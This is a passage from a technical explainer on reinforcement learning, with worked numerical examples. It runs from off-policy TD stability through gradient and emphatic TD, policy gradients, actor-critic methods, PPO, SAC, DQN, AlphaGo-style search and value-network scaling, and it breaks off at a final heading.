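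Without bootstrapping, the target for X is the actual return of zero, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. But the program then has to wait for the return, which is noisy. Off-policy data make the noise much worse, because the importance ratios for all the later actions are multiplied together. In Baird's example, a run of ten solid actions would get a weight of 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, and any run with a dashed action would get a weight of zero.

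Without off-policy data, the program can't use Q-learning or learn from old records and demonstrations. Data from a policy close to the greedy one may be enough for Q-learning to converge. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) gives a convergence condition of this kind for linear functions, which is easier to meet when γ is small. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant of Q-learning that limits the size of the estimates, computes its targets from an older copy of the weights, and is provably stable with linear functions.

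### Gradient TD

The TD update ignores how the weights affect the target, so it is not true gradient descent on any error. Baird's remedy was to include that effect by using gradient descent on the squared Bellman error, which is the square of the average TD error in each state. For X this error is (0.8w)², and half its gradient is 0.64w, so each update multiplies w by 0.936 instead of 1.08.

However, when next states are random, an unbiased update needs two independent next states from the same state, which usually only a simulator can supply. Sutton and Barto also construct two processes that produce exactly the same features and rewards but have different Bellman errors and different best weights. A program that sees only features and rewards therefore couldn't determine which weights to choose, even with unlimited data.

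Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008, reduce only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. This part can be learned from data. A widely used version, called TDC, keeps a second set of weights h that predicts the TD error from the features. When the data need no importance ratios, its updates are

w ← w + α[δx − γx′(x · h)]

h ← h + η[δ − x · h]x

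where x and x′ are the features of the current and next states and η is a second step size. In X, h approaches the TD error of 0.8w. The correction is then 0.9 × 2 × 0.8w = 1.44w, which turns the change of +0.8w into −0.64w. The second set of weights has to learn faster than the first, or the correction lags behind.

This roughly doubles the computation per step and adds a second step size to tune. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TDC as nearly as fast as ordinary TD learning and proves that it also converges with eligibility traces. But Yao (2023) points out in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that gradient TD, though stable, is very slow on Baird's counterexample. *R-GTD* (2026) adds a regularization term to deal with redundant features. Over 30 runs on Baird's problem, its best setting ended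 at an average distance of 0.73 from the correct weights, compared with 1.58 for the standard method GTD2, though the results of both varied a lot between runs.

### Emphatic TD

Sutton and colleagues took a different approach in 2015. Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary TD update and a single set of weights, but it multiplies each update by a number F, called the follow-on trace:

Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁

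Here ρₜ₋₁ is the importance ratio of the previous action. On average, F gives extra weight to the states that the policy under evaluation would go on to visit.

Suppose the agent tosses a coin in each state to decide whether to go to X or Y next. It then visits both equally often, and ordinary off-policy TD diverges because the average update of +0.8w in X outweighs the −0.4w in Y. Emphatic TD weights each update by the trace, which averages 1 in X and 19 in Y. The average updates become +0.8w and −7.6w, so together they shrink w. Sutton and colleagues proved that the average update of linear emphatic TD is always stable in this sense.

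There is enormous variation around the average. Each move to Y has an importance ratio of 2, so it multiplies the trace by about 1.8, while a move to X resets the trace to 1. After ten moves to Y in a row, which happens about once in a thousand tries, the trace is 802. With a step size of 0.1, the next move to Y would then multiply w by −63. The trace has infinite variance both here and in Baird's example. Emphatic TD can therefore be stable on average while its estimates become very inaccurate in an actual run.

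Huizhen Yu proved in *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) that the estimates converge with probability one if the step sizes shrink suitably. They can still take wild values along the way. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original method converges on a two-state problem but diverges on Baird's. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) stresses that the stability theorem concerns the expected update of a linear method and doesn't extend to neural networks that learn the weighting. In *Regularized Centered Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by subtracting a common drift from the TD errors, and found that doing this naively can destroy even the stability of the average update.

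*An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) describes a simpler way to reduce the variance, which is to replace γ in the trace with a smaller number β. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary off-policy TD, and β = γ gives the full emphatic method. In the coin-tossing example, the average update is stable for any β above 1/3, and the variance of the trace is finite for any β below about 0.71. With β = 0.5, ten moves to Y in a row raise the trace only to 11. Baird's example has no comparable range of β, because its importance ratio is 7 and the variance is therefore finite only if β is below about 0.38.

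## From 1992: policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Q-learning and its relatives learn values and choose the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change in one estimate can therefore switch the agent's action in a state, which changes the states it visits and the data it learns from next. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) identify these jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge. Policy gradient methods instead give the policy its own adjustable parameters and move them in the direction that raises the expected return. Many of these methods still learn a value function, which they use to judge the actions the policy chooses.

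### Policies with adjustable parameters

The simplest such policy for two actions is logistic. It has one parameter θ, and the agent goes right with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the agent chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2, and as θ grows, p approaches 1. With more actions, the agent computes a preference h(s, a) for each, often with a neural network, and takes action a with probability e^(h(s, a)) divided by the sum of e^(h(s, b)) over all actions b. Unlike estimates of action values, which settle at particular numbers, these preferences can keep growing until the policy is almost deterministic, as Sutton and Barto explain.

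An action may also be a real number, such as the torque of a motor. The parameters can then set the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action. A greedy agent, by contrast, would have to search infinitely many actions for the best one at every step.

Sometimes the best available policy is random. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three cells and a goal, where left and right have swapped effects in the middle cell and the agent can't tell the cells apart. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has to favour the same action everywhere. It takes about 44 steps on average to reach the goal if it favours right and 82 if it favours left. An agent that goes right with probability 0.59 takes fewer than 12 on average.

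### The policy gradient theorem

Let J(θ) be the value of the starting state under the policy with parameters θ. Gradient ascent repeats the update θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter. Computing ∇J is difficult because a change in θ affects how often the agent visits each state as well as what it does there, and those frequencies depend on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know.

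The way round this starts from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)Qπ(s, a). By the product rule,

∇Vπ(s) = Σₐ [Qπ(s, a)∇π(a | s) + π(a | s)∇Qπ(s, a)]

An action value is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so ∇Qπ(s, a) is just γ times the expected gradient of the next state's value. Hence

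∇Vπ(s) = Σₐ Qπ(s, a)∇π(a | s) + γE[∇Vπ(S′)]

This is a Bellman equation in which the first sum takes the place of the reward. Its solution is therefore the expected discounted total of that sum over a run:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Qπ(s, a)∇π(a | s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ. The formula contains d but not its derivative, so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states it visits. Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis published a version for the average reward per step in 1998, and Sutton and colleagues extended it to discounted returns from a starting state.

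We can check the theorem in the slippery corridor. Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of going right in all three cells, the agent starts in B, and θ = 0. The discounted visits are 1.681 for B and 0.756 each for A and C. Going right is worth 0.54 more than going left in B and 0.6 more in A and C, and the probability of going right rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of θ. The gradient is therefore 0.25 × (1.681 × 0.54 + 2 × 0.756 × 0.6) = 0.454. Solving the Bellman equation again at θ = 0.1 gives B a value of 0.045, up from 0, which matches the expected increase of 0.1 × 0.454.

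### REINFORCE

The theorem still contains Qπ and a sum over all actions, but the agent takes only one action at a time. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, the inner sum equals the average of Qπ(s, a)∇ln π(a | s) over the actions the policy takes. The return Gₜ is an unbiased sample of Qπ(Sₜ, Aₜ), so the agent can run an episode and then apply the following update for each step:

θ ← θ + αγᵗGₜ∇ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the REINFORCE algorithm before the general policy gradient theorem existed, for tasks with an immediate reward or a single reward at the end of an episode. He proved that the average update is the step size α times the gradient of the expected reward.

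For the logistic policy, ∇ln π is y − p, where y is 1 if the agent went right and 0 if it went left. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². An action that did better than expected therefore moves the mean towards itself. It also decreases σ if it was within one standard deviation of the mean and increases σ otherwise, so the agent learns how much to explore.

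Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded. The episodic version was especially slow because it spread credit or blame evenly over everything the agent had done. It could also settle on an inferior action, although its updates always moved it, on average, towards the better one.

### Baselines

Much of this noise comes from the size of the rewards. Suppose two actions give rewards of 11 and 9 and the logistic policy starts at θ = 0. If the agent takes the better action, the sampled gradient is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If it takes the worse one, the sample is 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. The samples average 0.5, the true gradient, but their standard deviation is 5. Even the average of 100 samples has a typical error of 0.5, as large as the gradient.

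Subtracting a baseline of 10 from both rewards leaves +1 and −1. The samples become 1 × 0.5 and −1 × (−0.5), which both equal 0.5, so there is no noise. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, choosing the worse action once would cut the probability of the better one from 50% to about 1%. With the baseline, choosing either action raises that probability to 62%.

The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. For any baseline b(s) that doesn't depend on the action,

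Σₐ b(s)∇π(a | s) = b(s)∇Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s)∇1 = 0

The baseline should vary from state to state, since a return of 5 may be poor in one state and excellent in another. The usual choice is an estimate of Vπ(s), and subtracting it from the return gives a sample of the advantage. This choice doesn't quite minimize variance, but Williams cites experiments by Dayan in which the baseline that does was only slightly better than the average reward. On their three-cell corridor, Sutton and Barto found that a learned baseline allowed a step size 16 times as large and made learning much faster.

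### The actor-critic loop

REINFORCE with a baseline still has to wait for the end of the episode. If the agent uses the TD error δ in place of Gₜ − V(Sₜ), it can learn after every step. When V is exact, the average of δ after action a in state s is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), the advantage. The value function now works as a critic and the policy as an actor, the same division of labour as in the pole balancer of 1983. With w for the critic's weights, the loop is:

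1. Draw an action A from the policy in the current state S, and observe the reward R and the next state S′.
2. Compute δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S), with V(S′) = 0 if S′ is terminal.
3. Update the critic: w ← w + α_w δ∇V(S).
4. Update the actor: θ ← θ + α_θ γᵗδ∇ln π(A | S).
5. Continue from S′.

In the slippery corridor, the coin-tossing agent's exact values for A, B and C are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. When the agent chooses right in B and reaches C, δ is 0.45. When it chooses right but slips into A, δ is −0.45, and the actor becomes less likely to go right even though the choice was sound. The average δ for choosing right is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.27, which is the true advantage.

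An inaccurate critic can bias these updates. But Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved that the gradient is exact, even if the critic does not match Qπ exactly, when the critic is a weighted sum of the components of ∇ln π and the weights minimise its average squared error. In the example with payoffs of 11 and 9, such a critic has the form w(y − p). With w = 2, it matches the advantages of +1 and −1 and gives the correct gradient of 0.5.

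Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, made the same observation independently. They also dealt with a problem that arises when the actor and critic learn at the same time, because each change in the policy changes the values that the critic should learn. They made the actor's step size shrink faster than the critic's, so that the ratio of the first to the second goes to zero. With steps of 1/k for the actor and 1/k^0.6 for the critic, for example, the actor's steps are 1% as large as the critic's after 100,000 updates. The policy is then almost fixed on the critic's timescale, so TD learning has time to catch up.

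Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that, with a TD(1) critic, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again with probability one, and that it converges to zero if the actor's parameters stay bounded. For TD(λ) with λ below 1, the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen threshold if λ is close enough to 1. They still expected λ below 1 to work better in practice because it is less noisy. The proof requires a linear critic whose features include the components of ∇ln π, and policies that keep visiting every state. A zero gradient usually means a local optimum, which may not be the best policy.

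### Generalized advantage estimation

The one-step TD error depends heavily on the critic, while the full return depends heavily on luck. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a mixture of the two. An estimate of the advantage that uses k actual rewards before it falls back on the critic is

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV(Sₜ₊ₖ) − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

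Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages these over all k, with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate with k above l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This sum has the same form as the TD(λ) update, but here it updates the actor. A program can compute it backwards from the end of the data with Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁.

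In the unlucky run, an agent following "always right" slips from C through B and A into the Pit. The policy always goes right, so the true advantage of going right in C is 0. With exact values, the estimated advantage of the first move is −0.28 at λ = 0, −1.62 at λ = 0.95 and −1.74 at λ = 1. A lower λ makes the later slips count less against that move, but it also makes the actor depend more on the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

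The discount factor γ also reduces noise, by giving less weight to distant effects. Schulman and colleagues used it only for this purpose, since they wanted to maximise undiscounted reward. Setting γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas setting λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong.

In their experiments, pole balancing worked best with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. They also trained a simulated two-legged robot with 33 state variables and 10 motors. After 1,000 rounds, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time, it had a fast and stable gait. The best λ for this task was between 0.96 and 0.99. When the robot learned to stand up from the floor, a value function always helped, but λ = 0.96 did about as well as λ = 1.

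Such a program should compute the advantages before it retrains the critic on the same data. If the critic had already overfitted those data, every TD error would be zero and the actor would have nothing to learn from.

### PPO

A policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so in principle the agent should discard its data after one update. Taking several steps on the same data often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), published in 2015, limits how far the action probabilities can move in each round, but it requires solving a constrained optimization problem every time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a simpler objective. Let ρₜ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under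 the old one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises the average of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.5 gains nothing from a probability above 0.6. An action with a negative advantage gains nothing from a probability below 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still changes with the ratio, so the gradient pulls the probability back down.

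One round of PPO has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment, and record the probability of each action taken.
2. Compute the TD errors and the advantages Âₜ with the current critic.
3. Go through the data several times in small random batches. Adjust the actor to increase the clipped objective and the critic to reduce its squared error. A common target for the critic is its old estimate plus Âₜ.
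4. Discard the data and start again with the new policy.

If the actor and critic share a network, the program maximises the clipped objective minus a multiple of the critic's squared error. It may also add a small bonus for randomness in the policy. On simulated robots, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues used separate networks, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. They made ten passes over each round's 2,048 steps in batches of 64, or 320 updates per round.

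They compared several objectives on seven such tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and a score of 1 means the best result on a task. The penalties in the table are for changing the action probabilities.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
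| Best fixed penalty | 0.72 |
| Best adaptive penalty | 0.74 |

The first score is negative because the unclipped method ended up far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30, against 18 for ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that reuses old data. This measure favors fast learning. Over the last 100 episodes, which better reflect final performance, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

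Clipping only removes the incentive to move the policy further, so a large step can still overshoot the limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate trust region that requires less computation than TRPO.

### Soft actor-critic

PPO needs fresh data for every round, which is expensive on a real robot. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, learns from a memory of old steps. It also adds a bonus to the reward for the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness equal to the average of −ln π(a | s). A temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The value of a state becomes

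V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − τ ln π(a | s)]

where the average is over actions drawn from the policy. The best policy for given action values then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). With payoffs of 11 and 9 and τ = 1, it takes the better action 88% of the time. The expected payoff is 10.76 and the entropy is 0.37, so the state is worth 11.13, more than either action pays. SAC's values are therefore not forecasts of reward alone.

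After each step in the environment, or after a few, the program does the following:

1. Store the state, action, reward and next state in memory, and draw a random batch of stored steps.
2. For each stored step (s, a, r, s′), draw a new action a′ from the current policy in s′ and compute the target r + γ[Q̄(s′, a′) − τ ln π(a′ | s′)]. If s′ is terminal, the target is just r. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic.
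3. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.
4. Draw a new action a in each stored state s, and adjust the actor to reduce τ ln π(a | s) − Q(s, a).
5. Move the weights of Q̄ a small way towards those of Q.

In step 4, the program computes the random action as μ + σz, where z is random noise. It can then follow the gradient from the critic through the action to the actor's parameters, a technique Williams described in 1992. Implementations commonly train two critics and use the lower estimate to counter the kind of overestimation seen in Q-learning.

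Like Q-learning, SAC can learn from old data without importance ratios. But it combines all three parts of the deadly triad, and Haarnoja and colleagues proved convergence only for an exact version with a table and finitely many actions.

The temperature τ was hard to set at first, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing τ by ten. In a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues had the program adjust τ automatically to keep the average entropy near a target. They reported better results than earlier on-policy and off-policy methods on simulated control tasks, with little variation between runs. They also used SAC to train a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects.

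### Values first, policy first, or both

Learning values first works well when there are few actions to compare. It also works well when experience is hard to collect, because Q-learning can reuse old steps and other agents' records. Learning a policy directly is better suited to continuous actions and to tasks with hidden information, such as poker, where a good player must bluff with a certain probability. A policy can also be easier to represent than a value function. In the slippery corridor, a policy with one parameter can come as close as we like to always moving right, but no single weight gave the exact values of all three cells. Sutton and Barto cite the video game Tetris as a case where the policy is simpler. Convergence is also easier to prove for a smooth policy, though usually only to a local optimum, because small parameter changes alter the policy only slightly.

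Actor-only and critic-only methods each have a weakness that combining them helps to correct. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that an actor-only method estimates each new gradient from scratch, without using earlier estimates. A critic retains that information and reduces the noise in the gradient estimates. A critic-only method may approximate the values well and still produce a poor policy, while an actor improves the expected return directly.

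Most successful methods since 2015 therefore use both a learned policy and a learned value function. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, and in 2026 its standard form still includes a learned value function and generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The main exception is training language models, where the critic is a large language model too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a return to simpler, REINFORCE-style methods, which save memory by omitting the critic.

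## From 2013: value functions in deep neural networks

After TD-Gammon, researchers spent about twenty years trying to repeat its success with neural networks in other domains. They often got bad policies or weights that grew without limit, as Parr recalls in *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), and much of the field retreated to linear functions with carefully chosen features. That changed when DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Its program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned action values for video games directly from screen images. It beat earlier methods on six of seven games, according to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to NS-SHAFT Game Signal Control*. DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, so it could easily have diverged.

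### How DQN learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described an improved version and tested it on 49 Atari games. The input is the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, feed a layer of 512 units, which feeds one output for each action. One pass through the network therefore gives the value of every available action, and each game has between 4 and 18 actions.

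The network's weights θ are adjusted to reduce the average of

[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

This is the squared TD error of Q-learning, except that the target uses θ⁻, an older copy of the weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action with an ε-greedy policy. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1.
2. Store the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory that holds the million most recent frames.
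3. Draw 32 stored steps at random and compute the target for each. If the episode ended there, the target is just r.
4. Change θ to reduce the errors, treating any error outside the range from −1 to 1 as if it were at the limit.
5. After a fixed number of updates, copy θ into θ⁻. The network that uses θ⁻ is called the target network.

The reward is the change in the game's score, but the program replaces any change above 1 with +1 and any change below −1 with −1. This let Mnih and colleagues use the same step size for every game, but the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. In games with several lives, losing one ends the training episode.

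Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same design and settings, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play scores zero. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. Games that require planning far ahead, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were still a major challenge.

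The learned values made sense in games where Mnih and colleagues inspected them. In one rally of Pong, all actions had a value of about 0.7 while the ball was approaching the agent's paddle. A moment later, the value of moving up was still high, but the value of moving down had dropped to −0.9 because that would make the agent miss the ball and lose a point.

### Why it usually doesn't diverge

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly alike, so an agent that learns from them in order makes almost the same update many times. A new greedy action also changes the data the agent learns from next, creating the feedback loop described earlier. Replay counters both problems by mixing steps from many earlier moments and policies. It also lets the agent learn from each step more than once.

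Another kind of feedback occurs when raising a state's value also raises its target, which caused the divergence in the two-state example. The target network delays this effect by holding θ⁻ fixed for a while.

In that example, updating only state X, and never its successor Y, multiplied the weight w by about 2,200 in 100 updates. With a target network refreshed every ten updates, the factor is about 66. The weight grows more slowly, but still without limit. Replay can help more, because a memory of the agent's own steps includes many from Y, where each update shrinks w. A memory full of another agent's steps might not have this effect.

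Mnih and colleagues also trained DQN for 10 million frames with either or both of these parts switched off. Parr reproduces the scores for five games:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

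Replay made the larger difference in every game except Seaquest. Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders were also among the five games the team had used to choose its settings, so the table may make the full design look slightly better than it is. Parr stresses that DQN still has no guarantee of stability or performance. He adds that irrelevant graphics on the screen can make it behave strangely, and that there is some evidence that it memorises solutions.

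### A value network inside a search

DQN chooses a move from the screen without looking ahead. In board games, where the rules are known, a program can also search through future moves and use a value network to estimate how good the positions are where the search stops. DeepMind's AlphaGo used this combination to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its policy network gave a probability for each move, so the search did not have to consider every move. To avoid playing every line to the end, AlphaGo used a value network that predicted the winner from a position.

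AlphaGo's successors use a simplified form of the search. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q(s, a) + cP(s, a)√N(s)/(1 + N(s, a)) until the search reaches a new position. P is the policy network's probability, and N counts earlier visits to the position or the move. The second term therefore favours moves that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried.
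2. Evaluate the new position with the value network.
3. Add the result to the average Q of every move on the way there, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

After many simulations, often 800 or 1,600, the program plays the move it visited most. This move is usually better than the one the policy network rated highest, because an initially promising move gets fewer visits once the search finds that it leads to bad positions.

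The original AlphaGo evaluated positions by averaging its value network's estimate with the result of a quick rollout to the end of the game. This mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The value network had been difficult to train. When DeepMind used all the positions from each game, many were nearly identical, like the frames in DQN, and together they added little more than a single example would have. The network memorised the games, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on thirty million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

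AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped both the rollouts and the human games from which AlphaGo had first learned. A single network gives the move probabilities p and the value v. After each game of self-play, the program trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

where z is the result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. This is generalized policy iteration again. The search improves the policy, the network learns to imitate the improved policy and predict its results, and the next search starts from there. With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the same network without search. On the Elo scale, a gap that large means that the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000.

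AlphaZero also applied the method to chess and shogi. MuZero (2019) did not need the rules for its search. It learned a model that predicts the reward, policy and value after each move in the search, without predicting what the board or screen would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set new records on Atari.

Researchers have since turned other problems into games of this kind. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* describes a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to an algorithm and earns a reward of −1. Even a perfect starting position has a negative value, because the value measures only how much work is left. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* presents AlphaProof, an agent inspired by AlphaZero that learned to find formal proofs by training on millions of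 problems.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

Meanwhile, other researchers improved DQN itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) used the target network as the second estimator that Double Q-learning needs. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replayed steps with large TD errors more often, which beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six such extensions and got the best Atari results up to then in both final score and the amount of data needed.

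One of the six changes what the network predicts. Instead of only the mean return, a distributional method learns how likely each return is. If Z(s, a) stands for the random return itself, the Bellman equation becomes

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′)

The best-known early method, C51, gives a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns. To compute a target, it takes the distribution for the best action in the next state, multiplies each return by γ and adds the reward. The resulting values usually fall between two of the 51 returns, so C51 divides each probability between those two.

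The corridor shows what the mean can hide. Cell B is worth 0.729 under "always right". Now imagine a second corridor with a dry floor, where the agent is certain to reach a Goal worth +1 on its fourth step. The start of that corridor is worth 0.9³, which is also 0.729. But the return there is always 0.729, while the returns from B look like this:

| Return from B | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64% |
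| 0.729 | 20.5% |
| −0.9 | 4% |
| −0.729 | 1.3% |
| Closer to zero, after more slips | 10.2% |

An agent in B ends up in the Pit about 6% of the time, and an agent in the dry corridor never does. You can't tell the two apart from their state values, however accurate those values are.

A distributional agent has this information but normally doesn't use it to choose actions. C51 chooses the action with the highest mean return, so it would rate the two corridors equally. To make the agent cautious, a designer has to change the rule for choosing actions, for example to one that compares the average of the worst 5% of returns. That average is −0.87 from B and 0.729 in the dry corridor.

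If C51 chooses actions using only the mean return, it is odd that learning the full distribution raises its scores. A 2024 study suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than learning the distribution.

### Classification instead of regression

Language models generally improve as they get larger, but larger value networks often did worse. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) suspected that training with squared error was the cause. Most large networks learn by classification. They assign a probability to each of several classes, and training raises the probability of the right one. C51 also learns this way. Farebrother and colleagues asked whether an ordinary value network would benefit from classification without learning the distribution of returns.

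Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into bins. It computes the usual target, places a normal distribution around it and gives each bin the probability that falls inside it. With bins 0.1 wide, a target of 0.729 and the recommended spread of 0.75 bin widths, the bin centred on 0.7 gets 46%, the one on 0.8 gets 34%, the one on 0.6 gets 14% and the one on 0.9 gets 5%. The network learns to match these probabilities, and the mean of its output serves as the value. The spread is the same for every target, so it contains no information about risk.

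On 60 Atari games, with 200 million frames each, HL-Gauss did better than both squared error and C51. This suggests that the loss function mattered more to C51's success than the distribution of returns. Farebrother and colleagues then tried larger networks:

| Task | Network | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, one network each | Up to 8 "experts" | Squared error | About 30% |
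| 40 Atari games, one network for all | 80 million weights | Best earlier result | About 45% |
| Wordle | 125 million weights | Squared error | 40% |
| Lifting 17 kitchen objects in simulation | 60 million weights | Squared error | 67% at the peak |

Only some of these results concern scaling. In the first row, classification raised scores by about 30% however many experts the network had, so it did not make size more useful. The clearest evidence about scaling comes from a network that learned 63 variants of the game Asteroids. As the network grew to 44 million weights, its performance fell considerably with squared error but rose slightly with HL-Gauss.

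Classification does better partly because it handles noise better. Atari experiments usually repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. When Farebrother and colleagues switched this off, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well. When they added noise to the rewards, performance dropped less with classification than with squared error. Changing the form of the network's output but keeping the squared error brought no gain.

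The same study suggests that a large enough value network can replace some search. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict the action values that the chess engine Stockfish 16 had computed for positions from ten million games. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the largest network, which did no search of its own, nearly matched AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move. Its training still depended on search, though, because Stockfish had searched to label the 15 billion training examples.

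### Trading data for computation

A designer who wants better results from a value-based method can collect more data or make more updates with the data available. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange rate between the two. They ran three algorithms, including soft actor-critic, on 12 simulated control tasks and varied σ, the number of updates per step of new data. The data needed to reach a given score followed the formula

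D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to the results. As an illustration, suppose a task needs at least 100,000 steps, plus another 200,000 when σ = 1. If α is 0.5, raising σ to 4 halves the additional amount. The total falls from 300,000 steps to 200,000, but the number of updates rises from 300,000 to 800,000.

More updates on the same data can also make a network overfit or lose its ability to fit later targets. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and the best step size both fall as σ rises, again by power laws. Many earlier experiments kept both fixed, which may be why value learning had a reputation for scaling unpredictably. Rybkin and colleagues tested their formulas by fitting them to all but the runs with the two largest budgets, and the formulas predicted the results of those runs well.

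The study used fairly small networks of fixed size, so it can't show whether larger value networks are worth the extra computation. *TQL* (2026) confirms that they often do worse. It traces the problem in transformers, the type of network behind language models, to a collapse of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input counts. Preventing this collapse let larger networks improve on difficult simulated robot tasks.

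### Errors over long horizons

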